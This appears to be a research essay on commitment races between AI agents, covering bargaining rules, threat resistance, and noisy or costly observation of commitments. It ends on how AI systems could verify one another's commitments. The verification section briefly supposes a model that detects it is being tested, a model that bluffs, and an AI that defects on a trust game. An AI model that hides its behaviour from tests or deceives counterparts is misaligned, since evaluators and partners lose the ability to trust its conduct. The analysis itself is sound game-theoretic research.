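Capable agents would have little need for these procedures if they all arrived at the same rule, but greater reasoning ability doesn't guarantee that they would. *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* points out that the ultimatum game has a stable outcome for every possible split. Replacing the players with computer programs that can reason about each other doesn't change that, because their interests are still directly opposed. People get around the problem by caring about fairness, and they often reject an offer of 20%. The post suggests that AI systems could do something similar, but they would still need a standard of fairness.

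One argument for convergence is that sufficiently capable agents will reason alike. If A and B use the same decision procedure, A's choice of a rule is good evidence that B will choose it too. DiGiovanni finds convergence plausible for many kinds of problems, because one method is usually the most effective. But he argues that bargaining is different, since how well a method works depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly dealt with users of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule will find that rule effective, and an agent with a different history may find Nash's rule effective. Agents that have not yet met any others can also differ in what they expect.

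Two agents that share a decision theory may still follow different procedures. They may accept the theory as an ideal but describe the bargaining problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts to approximate the ideal. In the worked case, they would also have to agree on which options are feasible, since a cap on A's share matters under one rule but not the other. DiGiovanni adds that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining before they are capable enough to have converged on anything.

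Symmetry is another reason to expect agreement, and it underlies DiGiovanni's expectation that fair demands will be widely accepted. But symmetry determines the division only when the sides are in the same position. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are both symmetric, yet they give different divisions when A and B value the resource differently. In his argument against relying on graded rejection, DiGiovanni assumes for the sake of argument that agents seeking a symmetric solution would all choose the same one, but the worked case suggests that this assumption is generous.

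The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more broadly for shared norms. He says civilisations that cannot communicate should ask what most others would agree to, instead of making a separate deal with each one. He thinks they would probably converge on some simple norms, such as getting others' consent before entering their territory. This argument may look circular, because each civilisation is reasoning about what the others will conclude from the same kind of reasoning. Critch's answer relies on Payor's lemma, a result in mathematical logic.

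Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose the agents will all follow it if they can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". Call this sentence S. The lemma shows that they will indeed follow the norm:

1. If x is provable, then S is provable too, because S follows from x.
2. If S is provable, the agents follow the norm, so x is true.
3. Together, these steps show that if x is provable, then x is true. That is S itself, so the agents have now proved S.
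4. They therefore follow the norm.

The argument works equally well whether x is "everyone uses Nash's rule" or "everyone uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule". It shows how agents can coordinate on a norm they have all singled out, but not which norm they will single out. Critch expects disagreement about what the norms are, and strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them. A norm of respecting others' boundaries might discourage some threats without settling whether the figure should be 61.8% or 66.7%.

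A rule might instead stand out because it has better properties than its rivals, and one plausible property is resistance to threats. Suppose A acquires a device that would reduce B's utility to −1 if they failed to agree, without reducing A's own. A's share then rises from 66.7% to 88.9% under Nash's rule and from 61.8% to 75% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so agents have a reason to build such devices under either rule.

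A researcher writing as Diffractor proposed the ROSE value to avoid this. The division it recommends doesn't change when one side gains a costless ability to destroy the other's utility. Diffractor proved that it is the only rule meeting a few natural conditions in a simple case, where one side chooses an action and the other can only offer payment. Diffractor had no such proof for two-player games in general, and some bargaining problems have several ROSE divisions. Agents can also still profit from some threats. If A would gain 10 from an action that would leave B 100 worse off, B pays A about 10 not to take it. Diffractor was unsure whether ROSE was the final answer and went on to look for a rule more resistant to threats. That search is some evidence that reasoning can improve on the familiar rules, but it also means that agents who stop reasoning at different points may commit to different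 rules.

An agent that resists threats can end up worse off when it meets a less scrupulous one. Suppose A demands 88.9% because it has the device, while B thinks the device shouldn't count and A is entitled to 66.7%. Graded rejection requires B to refuse a quarter of the time. If A uses the device after each refusal, B's expected utility is 0.75 × 0.333 − 0.25 × 1 = 0, whereas always giving in would yield 0.333. Refusing may still be worthwhile if it deters other threats.

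The two sides could also bargain over which rule to use. In a procedure that the economist Eric van Damme analysed in 1986, each side applies its own rule. If the results conflict, they rule out any outcome that gives a side more than it just asked for, then apply their rules again. In the worked case, Nash's rule keeps giving A 66.7%, because removing the other options doesn't change its result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule first gives A 61.8%, then 64.4%, then 65.6%, approaching 66.7%, so B ends up conceding almost everything in dispute.

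Van Damme proved that Nash's rule prevails in this way against a broad class of rules. But if B foresees this result, it has a reason to reject the procedure. The procedure can also deadlock. If A wants to maximise total utility and B uses Nash's rule, neither changes its demand, because both rules satisfy independence. Bruner studied a procedure inspired by van Damme's and found that it favours the rule that maximises total utility. So even agents that agree to bargain over the rule may disagree about which procedure to use.

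In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto similarly argues that agents can't simply use the correct decision theory to find the nicest stable outcome, because they may disagree about what "nice" means and there is no objective test for choosing a decision theory. They also have to decide in advance how much their demands will depend on what they learn about each other. Making demands depend more on this information lets an agent adapt, but can also let others exploit the agent. The best balance varies with the agent's initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt incompatible policies.

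In Soto's example, a player punishes rival ideas of fairness, so the choice of rule becomes another contest. The table shows the outcomes in the worked case if each side can either insist on its preferred rule or accept the other's.

| | B accepts Nash | B insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on Nash** | 0.667, 0.577 | 0, 0 |
| **A accepts Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.618, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |

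This is a game of Chicken with little to gain. If B gives way, A gains 0.049 by insisting, and if both insist, A loses 0.618. In the mixed equilibrium, A insists 6.6% of the time and B 7.3%, so they clash in about one encounter in 200. Agents that saw the choice as a gamble would therefore rarely clash over these two rules. The greater danger comes from agents that commit to a rule because they believe it is correct and don't see that they are gambling.

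### What repeated bargaining selects

Agents that can't reason their way to the same rule might still learn it from experience. In a 1993 model by the economist Peyton Young, members of two populations repeatedly meet to play the demand game. Each player usually makes the demand that would do best against a sample of past demands, but occasionally makes a mistake. Any division can become a convention, though enough mistakes will dislodge it. As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that is hardest to dislodge, which is close to the Nash solution.

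To see why in the worked case, suppose some members of B's population mistakenly demand one percentage point more than the convention allows. At the Nash division, a member of A's population will give up a point if at least 0.01/0.667, or 1.5%, of the demands they sample are too high. The corresponding threshold for B's population is also 1.5%. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, the threshold is 1.6% for A's population but only 1.3% for B's, so mistakes tend to shift the convention in A's favour. The thresholds are equal where the product of the two utilities is greatest, which is the definition of the Nash solution.

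Young's result requires a long shared history. If it takes three simultaneous mistakes to dislodge a convention, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the wait is on the order of a billion rounds. The side that can see more of that history also does better in bargaining. AI systems that commit before their first encounter have no such history, unless they inherit a convention from the people or systems that trained them.

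*Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) shows that the outcome also depends on the rules of the game and the kind of mistake people make. It compares the demand game with a contract game, in which the sides get something only if they propose exactly the same terms. In the contract game, random mistakes lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead of Nash's. But if people depart from the convention only by holding out for terms that would benefit their own group, and the groups are of equal size, both games lead to the Nash solution.

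In their example, groups R and C have three possible contracts, which give them payoffs of (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). Nash's rule picks (5, 60), which has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (12, 20), which gives each group a third of its best payoff. If mistakes are random, (5, 60) is easy to displace. Once about 12% of C's members mistakenly propose (36, 1), R's members do better by switching to it. After that switch, mistakes by about 5% of R's members are enough to make C's members switch to (12, 20). If people instead deviate only to hold out for better terms, they have to get the other group to accept something worse. For example, about 71% of C's members must hold out to move from (12, 20) to (5, 60). This makes every contract harder to displace, and (5, 60) becomes the hardest.

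Group size also affects the result. In the demand game with intentional departures, Naidu and colleagues find that being the smaller group is an advantage, because a large enough fraction of a small group is more likely to hold out at the same time. By their formula, A's population in the worked case gets 66.7% if it is the same size as B's, 80% if it is half the size, and 50% if it is twice the size. This dependence on group size is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection reveals one fair division that any ideal bargainer would recognise.

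Bruner considers selection among the rules themselves. Agents face a variety of bargaining problems and apply their rule to each, getting only the disagreement payoff if their rules conflict. Every rule he considers is then at least neutrally stable, meaning a few newcomers using a different rule can't do better than the established population. Which rule takes over depends largely on how common each one was at the start. In the worked case, if Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky users take A's and B's positions equally often and success depends on the amount of resource they obtain, whichever rule starts with more than half the population spreads to everyone.

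Tore Ellingsen's 1997 model includes agents much like those in a commitment race. Obstinate agents always make the same demand, and responsive agents adapt to whatever demand they face. When everyone knows the size of the sum, the stable outcome is an equal split. This depends on the mix of agents in the population. In the ten-unit example, an agent that claims 8 gets nothing if everyone else obstinately claims 5. But responsive agents also earn 5 in this population, so their numbers can grow by chance. With d = 0, claiming 8 becomes profitable once responsive agents make up more than 62.5% of the population. With d = 10, the threshold is about 83%.

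So an equal split is secure only while enough agents would refuse anything less. The required shares of such agents, 37.5% and 17%, match the break-even refusal rates for a single opponent, because a greedy agent's expected payoff is the same whether one opponent refuses at a given rate or that share of a population always refuses and the rest never do. Every standard bargaining solution divides the ten units equally, so the example can't show which rule would prevail when the sides value the resource differently.

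In 2007, Dilip Abreu and David Pearce used reputation to derive a version of the Nash solution in which the disagreement point depends on how much each side can hurt the other while they wait. Their two bargainers can offer each other binding contracts and collect payoffs while they negotiate. Each believes there is a small chance that the other is a stubborn type with a fixed strategy. Flexible bargainers imitate stubborn ones, and each waits for the other to concede. As the chance of meeting a truly stubborn type approaches zero, either player can secure almost its Nash payoff by demanding that payoff and accepting nothing less.

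In the worked case, suppose A holds out for the Nash division and B for the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. B would lose 0.041 by conceding and A would lose 0.049, but B also has less to lose from waiting, because its payoff from conceding is lower. In the standard analysis of such a standoff, the side whose proposal has the higher product of utilities builds a reputation for stubbornness faster. That side is A, whose proposal gives 0.667 × 0.577 = 0.385, while B's gives 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. When stubborn types are very rare, B therefore almost always concedes immediately.

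This depends on both sides being equally impatient. If B's discount rate were about 10% lower than A's, B would win instead. The theorem also requires initial beliefs that include a rich set of stubborn types, one of which demands the Nash payoff. More importantly for commitment races, almost all the bargainers must be flexible and only pretending to be stubborn. Two agents that have really bound themselves to incompatible demands can't concede, however much their reputations differ. The theorem is evidence about which demand an agent would imitate before committing, provided the agent expects others to be able to give way.

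Abreu and Pearce's result also conflicts with the case for resisting threats. Two agents could each cite a theorem and still disagree about whether A's device should count. One that learned to bargain through reputation might count the device in its favour and demand 88.9%, while one that adopted a threat-resistant rule would ignore it.

### The theorem or counterexample that would decide the point

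A convergence theorem would have to cover problems in which the sides value things differently, and agents that choose a rule before learning the other side's rule. It could assume unlimited time to think, but not that the agents had the same initial beliefs or history, or that each expected the other to best-respond, because DiGiovanni and Soto dispute those assumptions. It would then have to show that the chance of the agents' claims exceeding the total falls to zero as they keep thinking.

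Two agents would be a decisive counterexample to convergence if they had coherent beliefs, considered every standard rule possible, and still settled on incompatible rules and kept them however long they thought. Bruner's result partly supports such a counterexample, because it shows that different populations can each have good reason to keep their own rule. It doesn't show whether a member of one population would still keep that rule after thinking carefully about strangers from another. If members of both populations would, capability alone wouldn't make their demands compatible.

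A weaker theorem could be almost as useful if agents also used graded rejection, because small differences would then cause few conflicts. For a demand of two-thirds in the worked case, the two sides' ideas of A's fair share would have to differ by less than about 0.7 percentage points to keep the risk of refusal below 1%. The shares that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give A differ by 4.9 percentage points.

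## How noise and costs of observation change the first mover's advantage

A commitment can influence the other side only if the other side learns of it in time. In the ten-unit example, suppose A commits to demanding h while B waits, and B sees the commitment with probability v. B takes what is left if it sees the commitment. Otherwise B claims the fair share of 5, the demands clash, and each side loses d. A expects vh − (1 − v)d from committing and 5 from waiting, so A does better by committing only if v is above (5 + d)/(h + d).

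For a demand of h = 8, this observation threshold is 0.63 when d = 0 and 0.83 when d = 10. For h = 6, the thresholds are 0.83 and 0.94. Smaller demands have higher thresholds because they yield less when they succeed.

A loses as much when B doesn't see its commitment as when B sees it and refuses, so the two risks add up. If B also refuses a fifth of the demands it sees and d = 0, A benefits from committing only when v is above 0.78. If d = 10 instead, A wouldn't benefit even if B saw every commitment.

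Poor visibility also makes players less likely to commit. Suppose either player can commit, and a waiting player sees the other's commitment with probability v. A player who commits while the other waits gains g = v(h + d) − (5 + d). In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with probability g/(g + v(10 − h + d)).

| h = 8 | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
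| d = 0, v = 1 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |
| d = 0, v = 0.8 | 0.47 | 32% | 3.4 |
| d = 0, v = 0.7 | 0.3 | 22% | 3.9 |
| d = 0, v below 0.63 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| d = 10, v = 1 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.4 |
| d = 10, v = 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8% | 4.6 |
| d = 10, v below 0.83 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

Both players do better when commitments are harder to see, provided they know how hard they are to see. If a player expects everyone to see its commitments but only half do, it will clash with half of the players who would have given way if they had seen the commitment.

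These figures also depend on the assumptions that a player who sees nothing claims 5 and that a player who sees a commitment believes it. If reports of commitments can be wrong, how a player interprets a report depends on what it already expected.

### When the follower already knows

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first-mover advantage. His example, which Turocy (2016) works through in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, is structured like a market with two firms. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

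| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the ordinary amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the ordinary amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader does better producing the ordinary amount, whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also the ordinary amount, and both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader can produce a lot. The follower then cuts back, because that gets it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5. The first-mover advantage is therefore 1.

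Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot for certain. If there were, the follower would know the leader's strategy, so it would treat any report of ordinary output as an error and still produce little. But then the leader could switch to the ordinary amount and get 6 instead of 5.

If the follower is instead sure that the leader produces the ordinary amount, it dismisses any report of high output, so the leader can do no better than to produce the ordinary amount. This is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, even if the report is wrong only once in a million times. More generally, as long as the follower always has a single best reply, the equilibria without randomising are the same as in the simultaneous game.

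In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result depends on excluding strategies that randomise. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. With reports that are 99% accurate, it works like this:

1. The leader produces a lot 99% of the time and the ordinary amount 1% of the time.
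2. When the follower gets a report of ordinary output, it is equally likely that the leader produced a lot and the report is wrong, or that the leader produced the ordinary amount and the report is right. The follower is indifferent between its two replies.
3. The follower always produces little after a report of high output, and does so 49% of the time after a report of ordinary output. This makes the leader indifferent too, so it has no reason to stop randomising.

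The leader expects 4.99, almost the full 5. In a third equilibrium, the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time and expects 4.01.

With an error rate of e, the leader in the favourable equilibrium produces a lot with probability 1 − e, and the follower gives way after a report of ordinary output with probability (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e). This second probability reaches zero when e is 25%, and Turocy's calculations show that the equilibrium disappears when reports are less than 75% accurate. Producing a lot lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and making the follower give way raises it by 2, so producing a lot has to raise the chance that the follower gives way by at least 50 percentage points. Reports that are 75% accurate can raise that chance from 25% to 75%, which is just enough.

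So with slight noise the leader may keep nearly all of its advantage or none of it, depending on which equilibrium the firms play. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory for choosing between equilibria, which selects the one that favours the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended part of the result to games with many players. Except in games with special payoffs, at least one credible outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium of the game with slight noise.

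### Doubt about the leader

The favourable equilibrium looks contrived, because the leader has to be unpredictable by just the right amount while gaining nothing from it directly. But a follower may also be unsure of the leader's move because the leader has private information. Maggi (1999) studied this case in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, summarise him as finding that private information can restore the value of commitment.

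Suppose, with Bagwell's payoffs, that 5% of leaders have private reasons always to produce the ordinary amount, and the rest produce a lot. A report of ordinary output now has an 84% chance of being right, so the follower should believe it, as well as reports of high output. Since followers respond to reports, the other 95% of leaders do best by producing a lot, and none of them needs to randomise. Their expected payoff is 4.98.

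*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that real followers always have some doubt about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They would therefore pay something to see what the leader did, so commitment can still have value. This is a good reason to doubt that Bagwell's result describes most real bargaining. But the followers' doubt has to be large enough relative to the noise. In the example, the share of leaders who produce the ordinary amount has to exceed the error rate. If 10% of reports were wrong and only 5% of leaders were of this kind, followers would go back to dismissing reports of ordinary output.

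It also matters whether a failed observation gives the follower a wrong answer or no answer. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the follower either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing, and the leader knows only the probability of each. If both firms produce the ordinary amount, the leader gets 6. If the leader produces more, it gets 7 when the follower cuts back and 4 when the follower doesn't. If the leader produces the ordinary amount and the follower cuts back, the leader gets 10.

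If the follower sees the leader's choice with probability v of at least three-quarters, there is an equilibrium in which the leader leads for certain. If v is below two-thirds, the leader produces the ordinary amount. Between those values, every equilibrium involves randomising. Two-thirds is this game's observation threshold because 7v + 4(1 − v) exceeds 6 only when v is above two-thirds.

A leader can keep its full advantage when a quarter of followers see nothing, but in Bagwell's game it can't lead with certainty if even one report in a million is wrong. When reports are sometimes missing but never wrong, followers who see the leader's choice can't dismiss it as an error, so the leader loses by departing from the choice they expect. For agents that inspect one another's code, a check that sometimes returns no result may therefore weaken commitment less than one that occasionally returns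 a false result.

### When looking has a cost

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies followers who can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only by paying a cost. Bagwell's reasoning also applies here: if the leader doesn't randomise, the follower can work out the leader's choice and has no reason to pay to confirm it. The leader can't influence a follower who doesn't look, so the outcome is the same as in the simultaneous game, however small the cost.

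Randomising can also preserve the first mover's advantage when observation is costly. With Bagwell's payoffs and a cost of 0.01 for looking, there is an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time and an ordinary amount otherwise. The follower looks half the time and otherwise produces little. Looking raises the follower's payoff by 1 when the leader has produced the ordinary amount, which happens 1% of the time, so the expected gain from looking equals its cost. The leader's expected payoff is 5 at either output level, so it keeps the whole advantage.

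Morgan and Várdy found that this escape isn't available in a large class of contests in which each side chooses how much to spend trying to win a prize. Suppose two lobbying groups compete for a ruling worth 15 to A and 10 to B, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If they choose simultaneously, A spends 3.6, B spends 2.4, and A's expected profit is 5.4. If A goes first and B sees the amount for free, A spends 5.6, B cuts back to 1.9, and A's expected profit rises to 5.6. But if B has to pay anything at all to see what A spent, the only equilibrium is again for A to spend 3.6 and B to spend 2.4.

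Randomising doesn't help A because, whatever A believes about B, a single amount of spending maximises A's profit, and A would always prefer that amount to varying its spending. B knows this and can work out the amount without observing what A spends.

The same holds when the groups choose when to move, as in a commitment race. In Morgan and Várdy's version, each group can spend in either of two periods. A group that waits knows whether its rival has acted, but has to pay to learn how much the rival spent. In every equilibrium, both groups spend what they would have spent if they had moved at the same time, so neither gains by going first. If bargaining between AI agents worked this way, they would not race to commit.

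The result depends on what the follower can see. Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments. In a tournament, luck affects what each side's effort achieves, and the follower can pay to see the achievement. A long jumper, for example, can see how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Even working out the rival's effort exactly wouldn't reveal the distance, so looking is worth a small cost, and the leader then keeps the full advantage.

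Morgan and Várdy's result may also depend on observation being all or nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's move. If the leader is the side more likely to win, one equilibrium preserves its whole advantage and gives it more than it would get with free and perfect observation. But Pelosse's leader can have a trustworthy party randomise its choice. This supplies the unpredictability that Morgan and Várdy's leader can't maintain, so the two results disagree less than they seem to. An agent that can bind itself to a random procedure is in the same position as Pelosse's leader.

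In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extended the negative result to standard models of firms competing on output or price. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In quantal-response equilibrium, one of the solution concepts they considered, players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. Because the leader might have made a mistake, the follower can't be certain what it did and has a reason to look. More capable agents make fewer mistakes, so they might lose the advantage of committing first.

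The result for contests does not apply to the ten-unit example. In that example, a player's payoff rises steadily with their demand until the two demands total more than ten units, then collapses, so a player can have several equally good demands. The example also differs from Bagwell's game, and that difference matters more for commitment races.

### Why Chicken is different

In Bagwell's game, a leader who is sure that the follower will cut back prefers to produce the ordinary amount. In Chicken, however, if A is sure that B will swerve, A wants to hold, whether or not B can see A's move. "A holds, B swerves" is therefore an equilibrium even without observation, as is "A swerves, B holds", and both remain equilibria when observation is noisy.

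When B's observation is noisy, A loses the power to choose which driver swerves. With perfect observation, B sees that A's steering wheel is gone and has to swerve. With noise, B may be so sure A will swerve that B dismisses a report that the wheel is gone. If A expects this, A does best to swerve.

With the payoffs in the Chicken table, though, B should swerve if there is more than a 10% chance that A is holding. If reports are wrong 1% of the time, B should swerve after a report that A is holding, unless B previously thought the chance of A holding was below about 1 in 900.

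Similarly, suppose that in the ten-unit example A either commits to 8 or claims 5, and B gets a report that A has committed. B should give way if the chance that the report is right exceeds (h − 5)/(5 + d), which is also the probability of committing in the original mixed equilibrium. The table shows how common commitment must already be for a report to persuade B to give way.

| h = 8 | d = 0 | d = 10 |
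|---|---|---|
| Chance of commitment at which B gives way | 60% | 20% |
| Prior chance needed if 1% of reports are wrong | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Prior chance needed if 10% of reports are wrong | 14% | 2.7% |

When a clash would be more destructive, A has to be more confident that B will see the commitment, but B needs less evidence before giving way.

The most dangerous case is when the two sides expect different equilibria. A commits because it expects B to believe the report of its commitment. B is certain that A will give way, so it treats the report as an error and holds. Each follows the equilibrium it expects, so they crash. More accurate reports make this less likely, because B would have to be even more certain beforehand to dismiss one.

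The observation threshold also depends on which outcome the players expect. Poulsen (2007) notes in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* that when neither player in a demand game sees the other's demand, any two demands that add up to exactly the total are in equilibrium. With ten units, these include 8 and 2, 5 and 5, and 2 and 8. If B would claim 2 without seeing A's demand, A can claim 8 whether or not B sees it. If B would claim 8, A has to accept 2 unless it commits, so committing to 8 is better for A when v is above (2 + d)/(8 + d), which is 0.25 for d = 0 and 0.67 for d = 10. The thresholds of 0.63 and 0.83 apply to players who otherwise expect an even split.

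### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with a game much like his. If the leader used its advantage and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both made the ordinary choice, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Huck and Müller made sure that no outcome paid both players equally, to limit the role of fairness.

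They divided 120 economics students into three groups of 40. Followers received a report of the leader's choice that was always right in one group, 99% accurate in another and 90% accurate in the third. In the groups with noise, each leader's choice went into a sealed envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the report written on the outside was true. Participants kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with reports that were 90% accurate.

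In the games with noise, leaders tried increasingly to use their advantage as they gained experience. Under Bagwell's equilibrium, they would have given up trying.

| Accuracy | Leaders using their advantage in round 1 | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10% made leaders more cautious at first, but the effect wore off. Huck and Müller thought that some leaders in the group without noise had become bored. Followers who were told that the leader had used its advantage refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas Bagwell's equilibrium requires them always to refuse.

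Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players might be playing van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, and the leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation that Huck and Müller describe, in which followers mostly take reports at face value and leaders learn this. The two explanations differ in what followers do after a report that the leader made the ordinary choice. The table compares them for the ten-round session, and its last row shows the participants' choices over all rounds.

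| 90% accuracy | Leaders using their advantage | Followers giving way after a report that the leader used it | Followers giving way after a report of the ordinary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagwell's equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium | 90% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Followers believe every report | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Participants | 71% | 93% | 8% |

The 8% in the last column is 3 cases out of 36, much closer to what simple belief would predict than to 37.5%. The sample is small and includes rounds in which people were still learning, but it suggests that the leaders kept their advantage because followers trusted what they read, not because anyone was randomising in the right proportions.

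Noise may not be the main limit on the first mover's advantage in games with more choices. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, reports that Güth, Müller and Spiegel tested noisy observation with 20 possible outputs for each firm instead of two. The results largely matched those of earlier experiments without noise, in which leaders produced less than theory predicts and followers produced more. Leaders in Huck and Müller's game may therefore have used their advantage almost perfectly in large part because the game had only two choices and no equal outcome.

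In a 2004 experiment summarised by Poulsen, Morgan and Várdy varied how much followers had to pay to see the leader's choice. Followers paid less often as the cost rose, and leaders kept their advantage when the cost was low. This contradicts the prediction that any cost destroys the advantage, but Poulsen reports that behaviour also didn't match the equilibrium in which players randomise. In that equilibrium, with Bagwell's example payoffs, followers look half the time whatever the cost, up to a limit, and leaders use their advantage less as the cost rises.

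Poulsen's paper is an earlier account of the bargaining experiment he published with Roos. One version, with 64 participants, gives a rough test of the observation threshold. In it, B decided whether to look at A's demand after A had made it. Looking was free, but about 11% of B players didn't look, and they tended to claim 50. A's most profitable demand was 50 in this version, compared with 60 when B always saw the demand.

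The ten-unit formula explains why it mattered so much that a few B players didn't look. If B always sees a demand of 60, the demand is worthwhile for A as long as B refuses it no more than 17% of the time. If B sees it only 89% of the time, that limit falls to about 6%. But the A players barely adjusted, demanding 59.5 points on average compared with 60.2 when B always saw the demand. When B didn't look, the two players together earned only 54 of the 100 points, compared with 81 when B did. People who overestimate how often others will see their demands can therefore keep making demands that leave both sides worse off.

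The order of moves can matter even when nobody sees them. Poulsen describes a later experiment by Huck and Müller in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Who moved first in clock time strongly affected what they did. He suggests timing can break the tie in a symmetric game like this one, but not in his own, where the players' positions already differed. Chicken is also symmetric, so two agents might treat the earlier commitment as the one that counts, even though it gives neither of them new information.

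### Telling the equilibria apart in advanced agents

Repeating Huck and Müller's game with AI agents would show whether leaders keep their advantage, but wouldn't by itself show why. A better test would give followers a report that conflicts with what they have good reason to believe. Researchers could use Bagwell's payoffs, tell a follower truthfully that 99.9% of leaders produce a lot, and give it a report, from a source that is 99% accurate, that its own leader produced an ordinary amount. A follower that weighs the report correctly against what it was told should dismiss it, because the report is about ten times more likely to be wrong than right, while a follower that simply trusts reports will act on it. If agents dismiss such reports and leaders learn to exploit this, Bagwell's argument applies to them.

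For Chicken-like bargaining, the test should vary how common commitment is. In the ten-unit example with d = 0 and 1% of reports wrong, B should ignore a report that its counterpart has committed to demanding 8 if only 0.5% of counterparts commit, and give way if 5% do. An agent that gives way in both cases gives the advantage to anyone who can produce a report. An agent that refuses in both cases either has a policy of rejecting unfair demands or is too confident that others will yield. Asking agents to estimate the chance that the report is right would help distinguish these two explanations.

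Researchers should also record what agents claim when they receive no report, since this determines the observation threshold. They should also record whether followers pay to look as the cost rises. If followers never pay, even when looking is nearly free, and leaders stop trying to use their advantage, the agents are playing the equilibrium in which commitment has no value.

Finally, agents from different developers should play one another, because copies of one agent may always settle on the same equilibrium if they share the same expectations. For commitment races, the most important figure is how often one agent commits expecting the other to believe it, while the other receives a true report of the commitment and dismisses it.

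## What it would take for AI systems to verify one another's commitments

Whether an AI system can see another's commitment, and how far it should trust what it sees, depends on what it can check. Suppose A announces that it has locked in a demand for 8 of the ten units. Before giving way, B would want to know that:

- the commitment exists, so that some program, contract or trained model really will demand 8 and hold to it
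- it binds the system that will act, since A could show B one program and bargain with another
- nobody can undo it, because a copy of A, a successor or an outside helper might overrule the committed system, like a friend waiting by the road with a spare steering wheel

In some bargains, B also has to know what A would have done without the deal. If B pays A to drop a threat, B wants evidence that A didn't adopt the threat just to get paid. Similarly, in DiGiovanni's example, Clippy couldn't easily check how Friendly would have behaved if Clippy had opted out.

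### Reading the other agent

Reading code works well when the code is short. In an open-source game, where players submit programs that can read one another before acting, A might submit a program that claims 8 whatever the other program does. B can see that it contains no instruction to claim less. No method can predict what every program will do, but A wants B to understand this one and so has a reason to keep it simple.

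A neural network is much harder to read. Its source code mostly describes how to multiply large arrays of numbers, so a model that holds firm and one that backs down can have identical code. They differ in their billions of weights, which are set by training rather than written by a person. B could test A's model on thousands of simulated conflicts, but the model might detect that it was being tested, or the real conflict might not resemble any of the tests.

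Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Their tools might reveal that A's model is planning to bluff. It would be much harder to show that the model will never back down, because that is a claim about every situation it could meet. B would also need access to the model's weights, which A may want to keep secret.

A could avoid the problem by handing the decision to something simpler. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of AIs that deploy subagents bound to auditable instructions. If A gives a ten-line program sole control over its claim, B can learn what the program will do by reading ten lines, but must still check that the program's control is exclusive and that A can't take it back. The advantage disappears if the subagent is a language model with written instructions, because B can't tell from the instructions whether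 the model will follow them.

### Paying to simulate the other agent

If B can't read A's model, B may still be able to run a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then choose its best response. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

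In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks away. If simulating it costs $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which they usually do business:

1. Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time. Trusting it blindly then costs Alice an expected $7,000 more than simulating it first would, leaving aside the price of the simulation, so she is indifferent between the two.
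2. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting succeeds one time in six, so it earns Bobble an expected $25,000, the same as cooperating.
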